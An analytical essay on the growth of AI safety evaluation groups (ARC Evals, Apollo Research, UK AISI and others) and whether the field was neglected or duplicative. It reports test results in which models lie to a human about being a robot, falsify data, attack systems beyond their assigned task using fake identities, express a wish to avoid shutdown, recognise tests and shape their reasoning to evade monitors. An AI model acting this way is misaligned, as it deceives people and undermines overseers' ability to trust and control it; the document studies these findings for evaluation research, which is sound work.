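Even if evaluation was short of people, other work may have needed them more. Chan worked at ARC Evals, but his September 2023 post was about gaps he saw elsewhere. He listed nine projects he would consider if he had a different job, in three groups: technical research and writing, grantmaking, and bringing new people into the field.

Chan's most specific evidence was about grantmaking. He estimated that Open Philanthropy gave perhaps $50 million a year to technical AI safety and thought it should give far more. He believed the main obstacle was a shortage of staff, since Ajeya Cotra alone was assessing all its technical safety grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which he called the main source of small grants for independent researchers, was instead short of money, and its chair was about to step down. Chan also described a severe shortage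 of senior researchers who could lead teams and train beginners.

These shortages affected evaluation too. Apollo Research said at its launch that a lack of funding was holding it back. It was $1.4 million short for its first year and could use another $7 million to $10 million. By contrast, in 2021 Open Philanthropy was advertising for projects to fund. Chan pointed to two changes since then: the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, and a surge of interest in AI safety that funding had not matched. A skilled person in 2023 might have added more testing by joining a grantmaker and approving money for two evaluation teams than by joining one of those teams.

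However, Chan's list cannot show that evaluation was less neglected than the work it includes. He was listing what he would do if he were not at ARC Evals, so he had no reason to include the job he already had. He was also "reasonably sure" that this job was one of the most useful things he could be doing. He spent only about eight hours on the post and warned that he was probably wrong about many of the facts.

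In the post, Chan attributed interpretability's popularity partly to the many project ideas its leading researchers had published for newcomers. There was no comparable list for capability evaluations or for research on deceptive models. This supports the view that evaluation was neglected, but it can also count against adding people in 2023. If newcomers had no clear projects to start on, many of them would have been slow to contribute, and one experienced researcher writing a good list might have helped more than several new recruits. Chan said he would probably start with lists for two other areas of safety research.

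*100 concrete projects and open problems in evals* eventually filled this gap. It drew on four months of collecting suggestions from more than 20 experts, including staff of Apollo Research, METR, government institutes and frontier developers. One commenter thought that many of the projects would qualify for an open funding call and encouraged readers to apply. By then a newcomer to evaluation could find both a project and a possible source of money for it, which had been much harder in September 2023.

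## Did later groups specialise or repeat one another's work?

In early 2023 few other groups did work like that of ARC Evals, but by September 2026 the field was much busier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's new flagship model, includes results from Apollo Research; Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses; and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Irregular, a security firm, published its own results on the same model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

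The value of these extra groups depends partly on how much their work differed. Together, specialized groups can test for more dangers, but groups that run similar tests can still catch one another's mistakes unless they all make the same ones.

### Apollo Research's reasons for a second team

Apollo Research explained in its launch announcement how it differed from ARC Evals. Apollo would concentrate on deception, while ARC Evals was looking at a wide range of abilities. Apollo would also use behavioral tests, fine-tuning and interpretability from the start. As far as Apollo knew, ARC Evals intended to use all of these eventually but was then relying mostly on behavioral tests. Apollo would also do basic research on interpretability.

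Apollo called its own approach "narrow and deep" and ARC Evals' "broad and less deep", and considered the two complementary. It added that a second team would be worth having even without these differences, because it was good to have several "somewhat uncorrelated" teams.

The argument for having a second team repeat an evaluation is that separate teams make different mistakes. Suppose a model can copy itself to a new server, but only if testers give it a tool for editing long files. A team that leaves out the tool will wrongly conclude that the model cannot copy itself. A second team may include the tool and get the right answer. But if the second team's engineers learned the work from the first, they may leave out the same tool, and their agreement will make people more confident in a wrong result. The value of a second team therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as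 the first.

Apollo Research and METR, the former ARC Evals, still study different subjects. Much of the 2025 work listed on Apollo's *Evaluations* page is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the main dangers it considered was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The two groups' methods seem to have become more alike. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and Apollo's 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra consisted of staged situations in which Apollo could also read the model's written reasoning.

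Apollo also learned something about its own methods by specializing. In 2023 it worried that testing directly for deception could be dangerous, so it planned to test for the ingredients of deception, such as whether a model has goals and understands its own situation. It compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. In July 2025 it reported that its tests for precursors of scheming were limited predictors of the results of its tests for scheming itself. Finding this out requires building both kinds of test and comparing them, which is easier for a group that does little else.

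It is less clear that the teams had different blind spots. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour argued that evaluators whose culture resembles the developers' will have the same biases and test for the same things. He noted that METR's chief executive had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and that senior people at UK AISI had led teams at those companies. Alfour was criticising evaluators' closeness to developers and did not extend his point to their closeness to one another, but people who trained at the same few companies may also share blind spots.

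Despite their shared background, evaluators have criticized each other's work. Christopher Summerfield, one of the UK AISI leaders Alfour named, co-wrote *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), which criticized the methods behind research on scheming, Apollo's specialty.

### The argument from spare talent

In September 2023 Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argued that AI safety as a whole needed more organizations. He thought joining an existing organization is normally better, but that existing groups were not growing fast enough to hire all the capable people who wanted to work on AI safety. He believed the applicants to Apollo's ongoing hiring round alone could probably staff a handful of new organizations.

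Hobbhahn guessed there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure included only people who could contribute within a month of starting a job. The high figure also included people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method for this estimate and was biased because he had just started an organization himself.

A few months earlier, Barnes had described almost the opposite problem, a shortage of applicants at ARC Evals. Both could have been right, since interest in AI safety was rising quickly and Barnes may have been looking for rarer skills. One person who replied to Hobbhahn asked why some of the advertised salaries were so high if there were so many good applicants. Another, an experienced machine-learning engineer, wrote that many safety teams had rejected him, and later added that the discussion had led to a good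 job. These replies are anecdotes and don't establish the size of the surplus, which Hobbhahn himself had said was uncertain.

He next argued that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organizations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise have been unable to work on AI safety, and some might have joined teams making AI more powerful. This is reasonable about staff, but it ignores other losses, including money. Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. At the top of that range, a group of five would cost $1.5 million, slightly more than Apollo's own shortfall for its first year.

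Grantmakers' time was scarce too. Replying to Hobbhahn, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote that she had held off on an open call for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. Even weak proposals that she turned down took time to assess. In Open Philanthropy's experience, giving new groups their first funding often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced, so it set a higher bar for helping someone start an organization than for funding the same person's training.

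Existing groups could also have hired more people. Hobbhahn doubted they could grow fast enough, since he wanted the field to become ten times larger every two years. Someone who agreed with him had talked to staff at several safety organizations and concluded that growth was harder than it looked, because large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction. Another person preferred new teams inside existing organizations, to reduce the risk of dangerous information leaking.

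Hobbhahn's argument does not depend on new groups doing original work. He thought it was fine for a group without its own research plan to spend a year or so replicating or extending other people's work while its members learned. The argument is weaker as a defense of evaluation groups in particular. He mentioned evaluations and interpretability as obvious examples of research that was already useful, but a shortage of jobs across AI safety is not a reason to create those jobs in evaluation specifically.

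### Easy to start and hard to do well

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised the opposite worry in July 2024. He suspected that people often worked on evaluations because they felt that something had to be done, without asking whether a particular test would help. He judged proposals by four criteria and often saw ones that met none of them:

1. Scientists can measure the thing rigorously, with few arbitrary choices that would let them get the result they wanted.
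2. The score is informative over a wide range of ability, and not only when a model crosses a single threshold.
3. The ability is clearly worrying, as hacking and deception are, even to people who do not already fear a catastrophe from AI.
4. The result would lead someone to do something useful.

Ngo thought that evaluations were unusually easy to start, and that this could hide how hard they are to do well. He expected their quality to be heavy-tailed, with a few worth far more than the rest. When asked whether grantmakers should have turned down some of this work, he said he still favored funding talented people to do evaluations and mainly wanted to change how they did it.

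For the third criterion, Ngo had given automated AI research as an example of an ability that worries only people who already fear AI. Someone objected that many people dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction, and that it would sound less like science fiction once AI was doing AI research. If that is right, METR's tests for this ability meet Ngo's criteria better than he suggested.

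Ngo's point about heavy tails does not settle whether to fund another group. If nobody can tell in advance who will produce the outstanding test, funding ten groups gives more chances of getting it than funding two. Hobbhahn had made a similar argument about researchers, answering the claim that a few people do most of the valuable work by noting that it is hard to predict who they will be. But this argument for funding more groups works only if an ordinary test does no harm.

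Harry Mayne, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, explained in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* how a poor test could do harm. Mayne thinks of evaluations as a way to decide where scarce researchers and money should go. Tests first establish that a threat is possible and then measure how likely it is to appear in real use. If a test suggested that models often scheme when they were only following instructions, grantmakers might move money to research on scheming from a more serious threat.

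Mayne considered the objection that alarming demonstrations attract new money, even if they exaggerate. He thought they probably do bring in more resources than they misdirect, but that the objection overlooked some drawbacks. Exaggeration could damage the field's credibility, the new money would tend to keep going to work on the threats demonstrated, and unreliable tests would make it hard to tell whether researchers were solving the problem.

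Mayne was responding to Summerfield and colleagues, who compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and too readily seen human traits in the animals. By Mayne's account, their main recommendations were to define the behavior carefully, include suitable control conditions and avoid overstating the findings. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that Sören Mindermann, a co-author of Anthropic's blackmail study, thought the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading would suggest.

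Anton Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that incentives favor less helpful evaluations. These writers all criticized the quality of the work, a criticism that would apply even if the field had only one group. None of them showed that groups were duplicating one another's work. But poor quality can do more harm in a larger field, because if four teams use the same flawed method to study scheming, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

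Some later tests do well on Ngo's list. In FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's test suites, models try to attack real software and hardware. Each challenge has an objective that testers can verify, and none has a planted flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any at the hardest of the four difficulty levels, so the suite can still measure stronger models. By contrast, OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests it uses to set safeguards, because models may already do too well on them for the scores to be informative.

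### Who came to test what

By 2026 several of the private groups had a recognizable specialty, but UK AISI works more broadly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers question sets in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models can write lab protocols and help troubleshoot experiments. The institute has also tested models on hacking, software engineering and alignment.

| Group | Subject of its tests | Example |
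|---|---|---|
| METR | Dangerous autonomy, including AI that speeds up AI research | Assessed GPT-5 against three accounts of how it could cause a catastrophe |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Placed GPT-6 Astra in six staged environments |
| Palisade | Resistance to shutdown | Published a report that ControlAI cites in its campaigns |
| Irregular | Hacking | Gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real systems |
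| SecureBio | Practical knowledge of virology | Supplied 322 questions about lab experiments |
| Gray Swan | Attacks that hijack a model | Ran 1,810 selected attacks on GPT-6 Astra |
| UK AISI | Several fields, including biology, hacking and alignment | Tested GPT-6 Astra for attacks outside its assigned task |

The private groups mostly work on different problems, though UK AISI overlaps with several of them. This suggests that later groups specialized more than they repeated one another's work. Broad labels can hide the differences. For example, Apollo and Palisade both study how models misbehave, but a model that lies about its work poses a different problem from one that resists shutdown.

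A specialist can also save others from repeating its work. SecureBio's virologists wrote and reviewed their questions, and several developers then used versions of them, so the developers did not each have to recruit virologists. This works less well when companies report the results differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' safety reports against a checklist of what readers need to know about a test, and found that the developers reported their results on SecureBio's questions differently. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, including those met only in part. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the best result was 11 of 23. Better reporting of existing tests would have helped more than another group writing virology questions.

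### When two governments tested the same model

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release on 5 December 2024. According to their report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Each institute used its own tasks and compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

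The American and British institutes got opposite results on whether o1 was better at hacking than the best earlier model. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. o1 solved 36% of the "apprentice" level challenges, and the best earlier model solved 46%. In software tests, the American institute scored each model on how far it improved a machine-learning model, and found o1 almost level with the best earlier model, at 48% against 49%. The British institute found o1 well behind on software engineering tasks, at 50% against 67%. Only the American institute published its biology results.

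Chance could explain part of the disagreement on hacking. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that the best earlier model had solved. Even if the two models were equally good, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that o1 solved all four of the challenges on which they differed. The British result covers only one level of difficulty, so luck probably affected it at least as much. The institutes also received a version of o1 that had trouble using tools. Both changed their software to work around this and warned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

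With both results, the institutes could say that o1 was largely on par with earlier models at hacking, apart from some extra skill in cryptography. The American result alone might have suggested a clear advance, and the British one a step back. In this case a second team was useful because it showed how little either team could conclude from a few dozen tasks.

### Overlapping tests of GPT-6 Astra

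The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra overlapped less. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the model. Irregular tested hacking, and UK AISI tested how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. Among these groups, the main overlap was between Apollo Research and UK AISI, which both tested whether Astra would sabotage research.

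UK AISI and Apollo broadly agreed. UK AISI had Astra work on AI safety research in a simulated company and found no sabotage. Apollo gave it a simulated study of AI welfare, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also included a control condition, which Summerfield and colleagues had wanted from research of this kind. In 20,000 further runs, the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm the AI systems under study. Astra never falsified labels in these runs, though at the earlier rate it would have done so about 34 times.

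This agreement is weak evidence that Astra is safe, because Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo found this in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. If Astra behaves well because it recognizes tests, more teams could run similar tests and all get the same misleading result. Adding teams would help only if some found a way around this problem.

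Outside tests overlapped more with OpenAI's own, and in one case an outside team found behavior that OpenAI's test had missed. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while working on hard hacking problems. OpenAI then designed a test in which Astra could cheat on such problems by attacking a nearby system outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did.

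UK AISI built a different test of the same tendency. It gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the assignment. In some runs it tried to slip malicious code into open-source software and used fake identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

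OpenAI had warned that its own test covered just two planted services and could not show that Astra would respect every boundary. UK AISI's result shows that the warning was justified, but the result is also uncertain because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. It might have acted differently if it had been sure that the targets were real, and UK AISI was running further experiments to find out whether it would.

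OpenAI and UK AISI mostly confirmed each other's findings on monitoring. Both asked models to follow odd rules in their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that can control its reasoning may be able to hide bad intentions from people reading it. In OpenAI's test, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length pieces of reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's figures were 93% and 48%. Both tests showed a large increase, though their percentages are not comparable with each other.

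Outside users see summaries of Astra's reasoning, and UK AISI also noticed that up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI's staff can read the full reasoning, so they had less reason to notice. OpenAI, however, tested directly whether Astra could evade monitors, which UK AISI had not done.

The biology tests are another example of useful overlap. OpenAI uses four to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, and all four cover practical lab skills or troubleshooting experiments. Different groups wrote the questions, and the results differed. On SecureBio's virology questions, Astra scored 56%, well above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is based on the scores of expert virologists. On questions adapted from the research organization FutureHouse, it scored 41%, below a threshold of 54%. On a set that OpenAI built with the consultancy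 Gryphon Scientific, it scored 63% and passed the 80% threshold only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra would have seemed far ahead of experts at this work if OpenAI had used only SecureBio's questions, and behind them if it had used only FutureHouse's.

An outside check is particularly valuable when the only other evidence comes from the developer. Before releasing GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that its own external testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every serious hacking-related jailbreak they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI, a capable second team that already existed, was unable to test that final version properly and so could not check OpenAI's claim.

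## Who was doing evaluation work in 2022 and 2023

Nobody counted the people doing evaluation work when the wave of new organizations began. The tests researchers published in 2022 and 2023 show roughly what existed, and one forum post estimated staff numbers at the end of that period. Companies may also have run tests they didn't publish, so the published work is only a minimum.

The published work included general benchmarks, tests of how models tend to behave, and tests of dangerous abilities. Benchmarks involved by far the most people, and tests of dangerous abilities took the most effort per model.

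### General benchmarks

BIG-bench, the shared collection of tasks that Barnes had used as an example of low-effort testing, came out in 2022. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions built its 204 tasks, which ranged from linguistics and biology to recommending movies. They aimed for tasks that language models could not yet do. The best models averaged below 20 across all the tasks, on a scale where human experts would score close to 100.

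Researchers picked out 23 especially hard BIG-bench tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that no model had beaten the average human rater on any of them. GPT-4 soon matched or beat people on 17. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its own results for GPT-4 because parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the model's training data.

A Stanford team published another large benchmark, HELM, in November 2022 in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). They tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 kinds of task. On the 16 main ones, they measured up to seven qualities, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the main tasks, and HELM raised this to 96%. The 4,939 runs cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of computing on specialized chips.

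A few of HELM's tasks were close to the concerns of people worried about severe harm. In the disinformation tests, the largest models wrote realistic headlines that supported a given claim, but they were less consistent at writing messages that urged people to act.

Liang and colleagues deliberately made little effort to bring out each model's full ability. They gave every model the same simple prompts to keep the comparison fair, and noted that better prompting could lead to very different findings. For example, OPT, a large model from Meta, scored 79.1% on a commonsense test when each possible answer came in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the answers came together as in an ordinary exam. Such a test is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because it can understate the model's ability by almost 50 points.

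### Tests of how models tend to behave

The best-known propensity tests from before the founding wave appeared in December 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. Writing test questions by hand is slow, so they had a language model write the questions and filtered out the bad ones. They produced 154 sets of questions on topics such as a model's political views and whether it would want to avoid being shut down.

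The researchers put the questions to models of different sizes, some of which Anthropic had trained further on human ratings of their answers. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions, a habit called sycophancy. They also more often expressed a wish to gain resources and keep their current goals. More training on human ratings made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

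The researchers did almost no elicitation. They asked questions and counted the answers, a simple method that Shevlane and colleagues later warned could establish little about what a model would do. But the method took little work, and a small team could test for far more behaviors with it than ARC Evals could with its replication tasks. Other researchers could also build on it. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, a November 2023 paper on sycophancy, could cite Perez's paper alongside other recent work on the same behavior.

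Another project ran a contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organizers sought these tasks because such problems could be expected to grow as models improved. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that they tested the entries on public models such as GPT-3 and on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which let them check that contestants had not picked examples that only one company's models got wrong.

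The nonprofit FAR AI, whose researchers worked on the project, reported in *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) that they had found only a limited number of such tasks. Later work showed that performance on many of them improved again once models were large enough. FAR AI also tested models' moral beliefs. The models usually chose the common-sense action in cases people would find clear. In cases where people disagree, some models still had firm preferences, which differed between models. FAR AI began in 2022, so at least one nonprofit was already doing this kind of research before Apollo Research existed.

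OpenAI ran propensity tests too. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes automated tests of how likely GPT-4 was to produce hate speech, advice on self-harm or advice on breaking the law. OpenAI could run these repeatedly while training the model. It also tested how often the model made things up, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the previous model at avoiding this in open-ended questions.

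These were useful tests of ordinary misbehavior, but none of this work recorded what a model did when given tools, a goal and a real opportunity to deceive its operators or resist shutdown.

### OpenAI's outside experts

OpenAI ran the broadest testing for dangerous abilities. In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's release, it began recruiting outside experts to attack the model and look for problems. More than 50 took part, from fields including biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and alignment research. They had access to early versions of the model and to later ones with some safeguards.

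Some of them tested whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that using the model sometimes shortened research by several hours without making the research less accurate. They thought this would help people with no scientific training the most. The model could modify some known compounds, but the testers could not get it to design new ones. Its answers were often too vague to use, and longer answers contained more mistakes.

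Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in a short piece of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was good at drafting deceptive emails if someone gave it background on the target.

Experts differed in how they elicited GPT-4's capabilities. Most of the findings seem to have come from people typing questions, but one tester connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database, and tools for planning chemical synthesis and checking whether a chemical was for sale. Given a harmless leukemia drug, this system found similar compounds that a person could buy. The tester's point was that the same steps might work for a dangerous chemical.

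OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was not comprehensive and that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It chose its examples to illustrate problems, so they do not show how common the problems were. The comparison with search engines is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no average time saved and did not say how many people took part.

Even so, this work complicates Barnes's claim that few others were doing high-effort tests of whether a particular model was dangerous. OpenAI's experts had spent months examining one model before its release, and they had covered biological weapons, which her team had not. But they were temporary advisers to the company that wanted to release the model, and nobody had the job of repeating their work on the next model.

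### ARC's tests of GPT-4

OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 so Barnes's team could test it for autonomous replication. The setup was similar to the one for text-davinci-003. The team wanted to know how far GPT-4 could get with a rented server and a little money.

They broke the test into smaller tasks. The model had to plan a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make a sensible overall plan, hide its traces on the server it was using, and hire people online for simple jobs.

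In one famous attempt at hiring someone, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

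The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could think of a lie and use it on a person, but much weaker evidence about how inclined it was to lie. The team was testing what the model could do, and OpenAI presented the exchange as a single illustration. Nobody reported how often the model lied in similar situations or whether it would have admitted the truth with a different prompt.

In preliminary tests, the team found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI released the model even though it wrote that ARC would still need to test the final version, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgment.

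### Twelve tasks and 48 attempts

The team published a fuller account later in 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They tested four agents, meaning language models connected to software that lets them take actions. Two used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March, one used an earlier version of GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest agent could only run commands and write down its reasoning. The other three could also browse the web and give subtasks to new copies of themselves.

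Each agent tried 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in the files on a computer. Others were to make a phone call through an online service, set up a Bitcoin wallet and find the email addresses of a company's new employees. The hardest were to steal a student's Harvard login by phishing and to retrain an open-source model so that it could handle longer texts. (The student had agreed to take part.)

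The researchers made all 12 tasks easier than replication. An agent that could survive and spread in the real world ought to be able to do most or all of them. Repeated failure would therefore be good evidence that an agent could not replicate, but success on every task would not prove that it could.

People watched each run and stepped in to simulate the results of risky actions, as in the team's earlier tests, to correct faults in the team's own software, and to overrule refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, the overseer replaced this with a statement that the model would make a plan, and let it continue. This happened ten times in one phishing attempt, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. The results are therefore almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 or Claude would normally agree to do such things.

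Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password, and the other five successes were phone calls, a search for a fact on Wikipedia and a list of popular BBC articles. The best agent completed four tasks, and no agent completed any of the remaining eight.

The failures were often strange. In one phishing attempt of more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student. It wrote a fairly plausible invitation to a Harvard event, then made a completely unconvincing copy of the university's login page from its own summary of how the page looked. Finally, it tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address and got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page.

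Claude's agent had to make sure that the program running it would restart after a crash. It guessed wrongly where the program was, then tried to test its work by shutting the program down. The researchers had supplied a dummy copy, but shutting down the real program would have switched off the agent.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate. They thought casual users were highly unlikely to get close without fine-tuning the models. They were much less confident about the future. They wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about models trained with around 100 times more effective computing power, unless someone also tested those models during training.

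They gave several reasons for caution, the most important being fine-tuning. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the early one, even though OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be more helpful and harmless, not better at replication. If general training helped this much, training on the tasks themselves might help far more. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the early version could also take in much less text at once and each agent tried each task only once.

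The design may also have understated what the models could do. The team set the models to give their most likely response at every step so that others could reproduce the results. In more than half of its failed tasks, one agent ended up repeating the same mistake over and over. The researchers acknowledged that slightly more random responses might have changed this. Giving each agent ten varied attempts would have been a more rigorous test, but it would have meant ten times as much work for the people watching.

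This was probably the most thorough public test of dangerous abilities in 2023, and it consisted of 48 single attempts by models that nobody had fine-tuned for the purpose. Barnes's claim that the field lacked high-effort testing partly applied to her own team's work. ARC Evals seemed to agree. On its early home page, it described its work as experimental and said it had not yet completed what it would consider an "authoritative evaluation" of any model.

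### Staff and money

ARC Evals grew from Barnes and three or four contractors and interns in July 2022 to a small team of employees and contractors in 2023. The paper on the 12 tasks has 13 authors, including Paul Christiano, who ran ARC as a whole. Its acknowledgments list nine others who helped develop the tasks or the testing process.

Apollo Research was smaller. In its mid-2023 request for donations, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, the group described a technical staff of six and a chief operating officer. The new group was also working on interpretability, so counting all six as evaluators would overstate how much testing it could do.

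Apollo Research announced in May that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June. It is unclear how much of the shortfall this covered, since Apollo may have already been expecting the money. Apollo had also received about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. This was enough to pay the existing team for about a year, but Apollo wanted roughly $600,000 more to hire three people. It thought it could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year.

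Apollo said it had more ideas for experiments than people to run them. A group asking for donations is likely to say this, but some of its donors had similar views. Tristan Hume wrote that there was "lots of room for more people" to work on alignment and dangerous-capability evaluations. Evan Hubinger, who gave $100,000, worried that Apollo might expand too quickly and that a small outside group would struggle to get access to the best models. Access depended on the companies, so more money could not fix that problem.

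The only estimate for the field as a whole comes from the *Shallow review*, a survey of AI safety research. Late in 2023 its lead writer, Gavin, estimated that 13 full-time staff at ARC Evals and about 50 elsewhere were working on capability evaluations. He put their resources at very roughly $20 million, excluding new government programs.

The estimate of about 50 combines people doing quite different work. Gavin's category included tests of what models could do and tests for signs of misalignment. It covered Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and researchers studying whether models understand their own situation. The copy on LessWrong also names a team that OpenAI had just announced. Some of these people must also have been doing other work, since Apollo is listed under interpretability too.

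The category also leaves a lot out. Gavin listed red-teaming separately and put a question mark where its headcount would go. He excluded secret work and evaluations meant mainly to support regulation, and he did not look for academics and company employees who tested models without describing their work as alignment. He also warned that the review probably contained more than ten mistakes.

The same review makes it possible to compare evaluation with other kinds of safety research:

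| Research area | Estimated full-time staff, late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Training models to behave well, for instance with human ratings | About 1,000 |
| Working out in full how a model computes its answers | Perhaps 80 |
| Capability evaluations, including some tests for misalignment | About 63 |
| Looking for indirect signs of deception | Perhaps 20 |
| Steering a model by changing its internal activity | About 20 |
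| Testing whether safeguards would stop a misaligned model | Perhaps 10 |
| Studying how a model's internal structure develops in training | 10 |

By this count, evaluation was one of the larger specialties in AI safety by the end of 2023. Only two of the areas in the table had more people, and some of the work in the largest was ordinary product development. This is evidence against the claim that evaluation was neglected relative to other safety research, at least by then. The situation in May was probably different, because some of the 63 people worked for groups and teams that started during the year. Nobody made a similar estimate for the spring.

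In absolute terms the field was still tiny. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a field of 63 people would have a neglectedness score of about 8.4, compared with 10 for a field of ten. The estimate of 63 is rough, but the score would change little if it were off. With 25 people outside ARC Evals the score would be 8.8, and with 100 it would be 7.9.

### How the answer depends on the kind of test

The published work supports the claim that there was a gap in testing for dangerous capabilities in early 2023. ARC Evals had about a dozen people at most and had tested models from two companies without fine-tuning them. OpenAI had brought in dozens of experts temporarily to examine one model for more kinds of danger. Google DeepMind was also working on tests for manipulation. Thorough tests were scarcer than tests in general, since somebody had at least looked at most of the obvious threats in GPT-4. A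 developer who wanted outsiders to spend several months testing a new model had almost nobody to ask.

Propensity tests were much more plentiful. Perez and colleagues alone had produced 154 sets of questions, and academics were already following up on some of their findings. Studying how models answer questions about shutdown did not require a new organization. Tests that gave a model the means and opportunity to misbehave were lacking. Apollo called deception "still neglected" while raising money to study it, and the claim seems right for this kind of test. There is no separate count of the people working on propensity, so it is impossible to say whether they were fewer than those testing capabilities.

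Anyone who counts general benchmarks can reasonably say that evaluation was a busy field in 2022, but very little of that work was about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. BIG-bench had 450 authors and HELM had 50, together several times the total that Gavin estimated for evaluation at the end of 2023. Most of these authors were probably contributing alongside other work. If each of the 450 spent a month on BIG-bench, they did about 38 years of full-time work, or nearly three years' work for a team of 13. Even on that cautious assumption, BIG-bench alone used more labor than the whole replication project had by then.

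## Would companies and governments have filled the gap anyway?

By early November 2023, five months after Apollo Research launched, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British and American governments had all announced plans to test AI models for dangerous abilities. If they would have done the same work as soon and as well without the new nonprofits, those nonprofits added much less than one would guess from how empty the field was in early 2023.

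### Creating work, bringing it forward and displacing it

A group creates work when nobody else would have done it, and brings work forward when someone else would have done it later. It displaces work when it uses up staff, money or access that another team would have used for the same purpose.

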